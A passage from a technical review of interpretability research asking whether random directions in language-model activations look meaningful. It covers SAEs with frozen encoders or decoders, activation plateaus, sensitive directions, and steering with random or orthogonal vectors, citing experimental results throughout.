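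Of an SAE feature's two directions, only the encoder direction, which detects the feature, corresponds to the direction in an input search.

| Version | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | decoder directions | encoder directions and thresholds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | decoder directions, within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points | encoder directions, thresholds and, within this limit, decoder directions |
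| Frozen encoder | encoder directions | thresholds and decoder directions |

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features in a 2,304-dimensional stream. For each of 200 features, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 top passages. It then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature, as half of them did. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

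The soft-frozen version scored 0.88, but training determined which inputs activated each of its features, so the high score is little evidence about random directions. Its decoder directions were also not very random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance that a soft-frozen direction could match a given feature exactly, but it can still align strongly with one. The fully frozen decoder avoids this problem, but its encoder is also trained.

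#### The frozen encoder

The frozen encoder is the relevant test because each of its features responds to a random direction. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 is well below the fully trained SAE's average of 0.90, but it is four standard deviations above chance, since a useless description tested on 100 passages would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some random directions in a trained model therefore activate on inputs that a short description can partly predict.

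These features represent only the far end of each direction. The SAE allows an average of 160 active features per token, so a typical feature is active on about 0.2% of tokens. The experiment also used a single corpus of web text. Clusters or dataset-level concepts could produce the same scores, and a description that works on web text might fail on novels or code.

Selection can make random directions look even better. In the sparse probing test, the frozen-encoder SAE classified concepts such as professions and languages with 64% accuracy using one feature, compared with 72% for the fully trained SAE and 50% for guessing. But the test picks the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will match by chance. A researcher who examines many random directions and publishes the most coherent ones has the same problem.

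The study also tested random directions matched to the covariance of the activations, which put more weight on the axes along which activations vary most. For frozen encoders, these did worse than uniformly random directions in five of six sparse-probing comparisons. The study does not compare description scores for the two kinds of direction.

The claim that partly random SAEs "match" trained ones is also too strong. Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 sparse-probing comparisons and 20 of 30 causal-editing tests. The interpretability scores come from a single run. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and they have good evidence for the narrower point that a high average score doesn't establish that the SAE found the model's own features.

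### What a good test would need

None of the experiments covered here combines human judges, several corpora and a check on new text to study a random direction in a language model's residual stream. Such an experiment would have to distinguish the three kinds of concept that Bolukbasi and colleagues describe, which isn't possible with top examples from one corpus. A description based on those examples should behave differently for each kind.

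| What produced the theme | Predicts new top examples from the same corpus | Predicts weaker activations in that corpus | Predicts activations in other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global concept | yes | yes | yes |
| Dataset-level concept | yes | yes | no |
| Local cluster | yes | no | no |

The test passages should therefore come from several corpora, cover the whole range of activations, and exclude anything the writer of the description has seen.

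Even a good description will probably work less well on weaker activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a Claude model rated how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted the description of each of four SAE features. The strongest activations fitted well, but weaker ones were less specific. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Klindt and colleagues saw a similar decline in image networks when they replaced extreme examples with images near the middle of the range. The useful comparison is how quickly descriptions lose accuracy for random directions and for learned ones as activations weaken.

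Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure the reverse, whether all text that fits a description activates the feature. This requires an unbiased sample of such text, and a feature may respond to something narrower than its description. Using ordinary passages with known activations partly solves this, if the sample includes enough passages that fit the description but don't activate the direction.

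The judges should not know whether a set of passages comes from a random direction, comes from a learned direction or was chosen at random. The randomly chosen sets are necessary because annotators in the BERT study often found patterns in those too. The test also needs many more directions than that study used. About 200 directions of each kind would be needed to distinguish reliably between 80% and 90% of them having a pattern.

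A study should include two groups of random directions. Uniformly random directions show what an arbitrary direction looks like. Covariance-matched directions help show whether a learned direction is special or just lies where activations vary a lot. A researcher creates a covariance-matched direction by drawing a vector from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance and scaling it to length 1. If three coordinates have standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, a uniformly random direction has on average a third of its squared length on the first coordinate, while a covariance-matched direction usually has more than 90% there.

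Prompts from token optimisation would help because they don't come from a corpus, so a theme in them can't be the result of clusters of similar passages. Each direction would need several independent runs, since one run can miss the main theme of even a polysemantic neuron such as L10.N5. If the runs for a random direction kept producing the same theme, and a description of that theme also predicted activations on ordinary text, that would be much better evidence of a shared meaning than ten similar passages from one corpus.

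## Interventions: does the model respond to the direction?

Top examples show how text moves an activation, but that movement may not affect later layers. Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, and both coordinates rise whenever a text is about music. If later layers use only the first coordinate, the top examples for the second will still be about music, but changing the second coordinate won't affect the output.

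An intervention tests this directly. The researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the size of the push, then runs the remaining layers and compares the model's predictions with the original ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability of token i before the change and q_i its probability afterwards. Identical predictions give 0. If the model first gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the push changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

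Adding a vector also changes the activation's length, so many experiments rotate the activation towards v instead. Rotating it by an angle θ moves it by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length. At 40°, that is 68% of its length.

### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. They used 10-token passages of web text and changed only the last token's activation, after the first layer. With random directions, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, the divergence rose immediately. The flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

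These random directions matched the covariance of real activations. Uniformly random directions had much less effect, so their plateaus were even longer. By the earlier counting argument for 12-token prompts, for more than 99% of uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions, no 10-token prompt reaches a cosine of 0.55. Rotating a perpendicular activation 40° toward the direction gives a cosine of 0.64. So at least in this layer of GPT-2, a push along a typical random direction can be larger than any short prompt could produce and still leave the output almost unchanged.

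Heimersheim and Mendel explain the plateau through superposition. They assume that roughly 100 of about 20,000 features are active at a time. A random push adds a little to thousands of inactive features. A network that computes in superposition has to suppress such small amounts, because ordinary interference between features constantly produces them. They acknowledge that the result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on artificial activations.

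The same flatness appears between real activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts with activations A and B after the first layer, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly and levelled off as α increased. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. They concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, each holding prompts with similar continuations.

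Janiak and colleagues illustrated the link to meaning with only three similar and three dissimilar pairs, and the contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. The evidence for the boundaries is better. Over 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, the jump was sharper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models, and it sharpened as OLMo trained. Randomly initialised models changed almost linearly. They saw similar results in Pythia, GPT, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

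*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. Fixing every MLP's output at its average over the interpolation removed the plateaus, while fixing attention outputs the same way made little difference. Each layer flattened the curve a little more, so the number of layers between the push and the measurement strongly affects how long a plateau looks.

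*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found boundaries like these in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers rotated one real activation into another and measured how quickly the activations a few layers later changed. Pairs of real activations usually had a barrier between them, a stretch where a small rotation caused a large change, while pairs of artificial activations with matching statistics usually did not. The real pair had a higher barrier than the artificial pair in 94% to 99.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

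*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations from SAE features with realistic statistics, but these lacked the plateaus found around real activations.

### Sensitive directions and the choice of baseline

If plateaus come from noise suppression, a push along a single feature should leave the plateau sooner than a random push of the same size, because the change is concentrated in that feature. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a version of this in a four-layer transformer by setting active SAE features to zero or doubling them. This raised the model's loss more than random changes of similar size did. He warned that uniformly random directions are a weak comparison, since they may fall mostly in parts of the space that have little effect on the model.

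Heimersheim and Mendel had no feature directions, so they used the difference between the original activation and another real activation. Pushing in these directions raised the KL divergence above 0.5 at a shorter distance than pushing towards an artificial activation.

A few months later, Heimersheim became much less confident in that result because of follow-up work with Daniel Lee. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that moving towards another activation also removes the original one, so that half of it is gone by the halfway point. This complicates any comparison with SAE directions, which don't subtract the original. Lee and Heimersheim therefore added "mixture" directions, each the difference between two activations unrelated to the prompt.

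They pushed activations before layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The pushes ranged in length from 0 to 101, and the mean distance between two real activations was 81.59. The artificial activations in the table below again match the mean and covariance of real ones.

| Direction of the push | Average effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | smallest |
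| One artificial activation minus another | much larger than uniformly random |
| One unrelated real activation minus another | slightly larger than the artificial version |
| Artificial activation minus the original | larger than either difference between unrelated activations, where compared like for like |
| Real activation minus the original | largest |

Most of the apparent advantage of real directions over random ones disappears once the original activation is left out and the random directions have the right covariance, although the average may hide differences in the shape of individual curves. Including the original activation shouldn't affect Heimersheim and Mendel's rotations, since a rotation ignores any part of the direction that lies along that activation. They saw the same gap with rotations, so including the original activation probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

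Lee and Heimersheim also found that every kind of SAE feature they tried had more effect than uniformly random directions. Compared with the new baseline, the artificial mixture, some kinds had more effect and others less. Features from sparser dictionaries had more effect, but this may only be because they lie closer to the axes along which activations vary most.

Wes Gurnee earlier found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than a uniformly random change of the same size. With the improved baselines, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusual on average, although the result varied by layer. The two comparisons used the same SAEs and model and differed only in how they defined "random".

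### Contrastive directions and their mixtures

A contrastive direction, like an AxBench steering vector, is the difference between two average activations, but the prompts come in pairs that differ in only one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built 33 of these directions, each from at least 30 pairs, for languages, programming languages and concepts such as gender and wealth.

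They tested whether a model is more sensitive to these directions than to mixtures of them, which is stricter than testing whether it is sensitive at all. They rotated activations from 30 short passages at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they set a threshold at half the smaller maximum response and recorded the angle at which the median response crossed it.

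Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles for two directions on their own, and α the angle for a mixture, with φ setting the proportions. They fitted the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

At p = 2, the mixture crosses the threshold exactly as easily as its parts, after adjusting for their separate sensitivities. Above 2, the mixture needs a larger push. For two equally sensitive directions in equal parts, the equation gives

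sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin α₁

so p = 2.42 means that sin α must be about 6% larger for the mixture than for either direction alone. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average exponents from Gemma 2 9B.

| Direction | Mean p (95% confidence interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
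| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between random real activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

MELBO optimises a vector to change later activations as much as possible, without using any labelled concept. Differences between real activations are the best control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them the same way as the contrastive directions but paired the prompts at random.

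The effect is small, but contrastive directions had exponents above 2 in all six models tested. The result held when the team changed the layer, the response measure and the text. When the team gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The exponents in the language models could therefore come from directions that approximate real features.

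A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions that maximise p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus may instead reflect general robustness, or a tendency to pull activations back towards a curved surface, without correcting errors in individual features. In either case, the model responds differently to some directions than to random ones.

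### Steering with random directions

Plateau experiments measure how far an activation can be moved before the model's output changes. Steering experiments use larger pushes and examine the text the model writes. A random direction can also pass a steering test.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to study how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 34-layer chat model, represents its default Assistant character and the personas it plays. They steered with each feature at twice its peak activation, in both directions, on 12 prompts that asked about the Assistant's identity or called for role-play or story writing. They sampled three texts per prompt in each direction, which gave 72 texts per feature in six groups of 12. A language model judged whether the texts in a group shared an effect, and a feature passed if at least 10 of the 12 did so in at least two groups.

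As a control, they ran the same steering test on 50 uniformly random directions per layer, with lengths drawn from those used for real features.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| Of these, effect too weak or inconsistent to classify | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| Selected SAE features too weak or inconsistent to classify | 26% | 26% | 21% |
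| Random directions that induced Assistant traits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A visible, repeatable effect is thus weak evidence that a direction is a feature. Some random directions had effects that the researchers could name, such as a "melancholic" tone or the concept of "burdens". But some SAE features made a persona offer help like an assistant, mention being an AI, or step out of the story to comment on the task, and no random direction did any of these.

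The absence of Assistant traits among the random directions is stronger evidence at layer 9 than at layers 17 and 22. At layer 9, 7% of the selected SAE features induced Assistant traits. If the random directions that passed had done so at the same rate, there would have been a 6% chance of seeing none among 36. At layers 17 and 22, the rates for SAE features were 2% and 1%, so seeing none among 30 and 20 random directions, respectively, is unsurprising. Unlike the random directions, the SAE features had also been filtered for activity in the relevant conversations. The control shows that Assistant traits are not a common by-product of strong steering, but it doesn't rule out that random directions sometimes produce them.

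The effect of random steering varies across other controls, partly because studies tune it differently. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left one score at about 3.22 in Gemma-2-9B-IT, while an analogy vector of the same length raised it to 3.94. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), random vectors came much closer to the targeted ones, scoring 62.43 on a multilingual maths test, compared with 65.87 for vectors built from the right language. That study chose the layer, position and strength by performance on validation data, which can adapt even a random direction to the task.

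*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets the steering strength separately for each context. Random directions steered this way partly succeeded on a film-review task but failed on several others. A strength that varies with context can carry information that the direction lacks, so a random control direction should get as much tuning as the direction under test.

A model's response may not concern a concept, since later layers evidently react even to noise that has no meaning of its own. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the activations of one sentence and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All eight models tested, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

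### More than 800 directions for one behaviour

Perpendicular directions can produce the same behaviour, so steering does not show that a direction has a unique meaning. Jacob G-W's *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) gives an example in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. He started with a MELBO vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model answer requests with Python code. He then optimised a series of new vectors to reproduce the first vector's activations at layer 16, keeping each one perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

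More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python. They had a length of around 20, much longer than the original vector, and stopped working when shortened to 7.

Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect even in a simple linear system. Suppose later layers take input only from the first of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one increases the first coordinate by 1. They differ only in the second coordinate, which does not affect later layers.

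The same arithmetic could extend to 800 vectors. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors could all have cosines of about 0.035 with a single "code" direction. At length 20, each would push the activation by 0.7 along that direction, which the original vector could do at length 7 with a cosine of 0.1.

If this explanation is right, about 6% of random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code, because in 2,048 dimensions that share would push at least 0.7 along the code direction. If they don't, the nonlinear layers between the push and the output must matter. Those layers can map quite different activations to similar ones, and the optimisation searched specifically for vectors with this property. The averages fit the simple explanation better than they first seemed to. The average of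 the first 20 vectors produced a refusal, but averaging perpendicular vectors gives a shorter vector, and rescaled averages did produce code.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalizes the linear argument. A small push v changes the output scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and we can't tell from the model's behaviour which of them it "really" uses. J depends on the prompt, so a v₀ that doesn't change the scores for one prompt may change them for another.

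Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as formality. This shifted the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. But if the steering vector is much longer than 1, the addition barely changes it. They also found that two vectors for sentiment in Llama had similar effects despite a cosine similarity of −0.54. But they compared the two steered outputs only with each other, so two vectors that hardly steer the model would also pass as equivalent.

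Large pushes make the ambiguity worse. A push αv moves the activation along every feature direction f by α(v · f). In the earlier example with 131,072 features in 5,120 dimensions, the best-aligned feature had a cosine of about 0.06 with a random direction. A random vector of length 100 therefore pushes the activation by about 6 along that feature, which may be enough to change the text. This could explain the "burdens" effect in Gemma, if the steered text reflected one overlapping feature and none of the thousands of others in the mixture.

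If activations fall into basins, pushes in many directions can end in the same basin, so the resulting behaviour identifies the basin but not the direction. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. A steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation, so on ordinary text the model may never enter the basin along the path that steering took.

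Smaller pushes that keep projections within the range that text produces avoid some of these problems. One can also remove an activation's component along v and check whether the behaviour disappears, but this test can miss a real effect. Danilov and colleagues removed single features they had already linked to a behaviour, and the behaviour rarely changed, probably because other features and token positions carried the same information.
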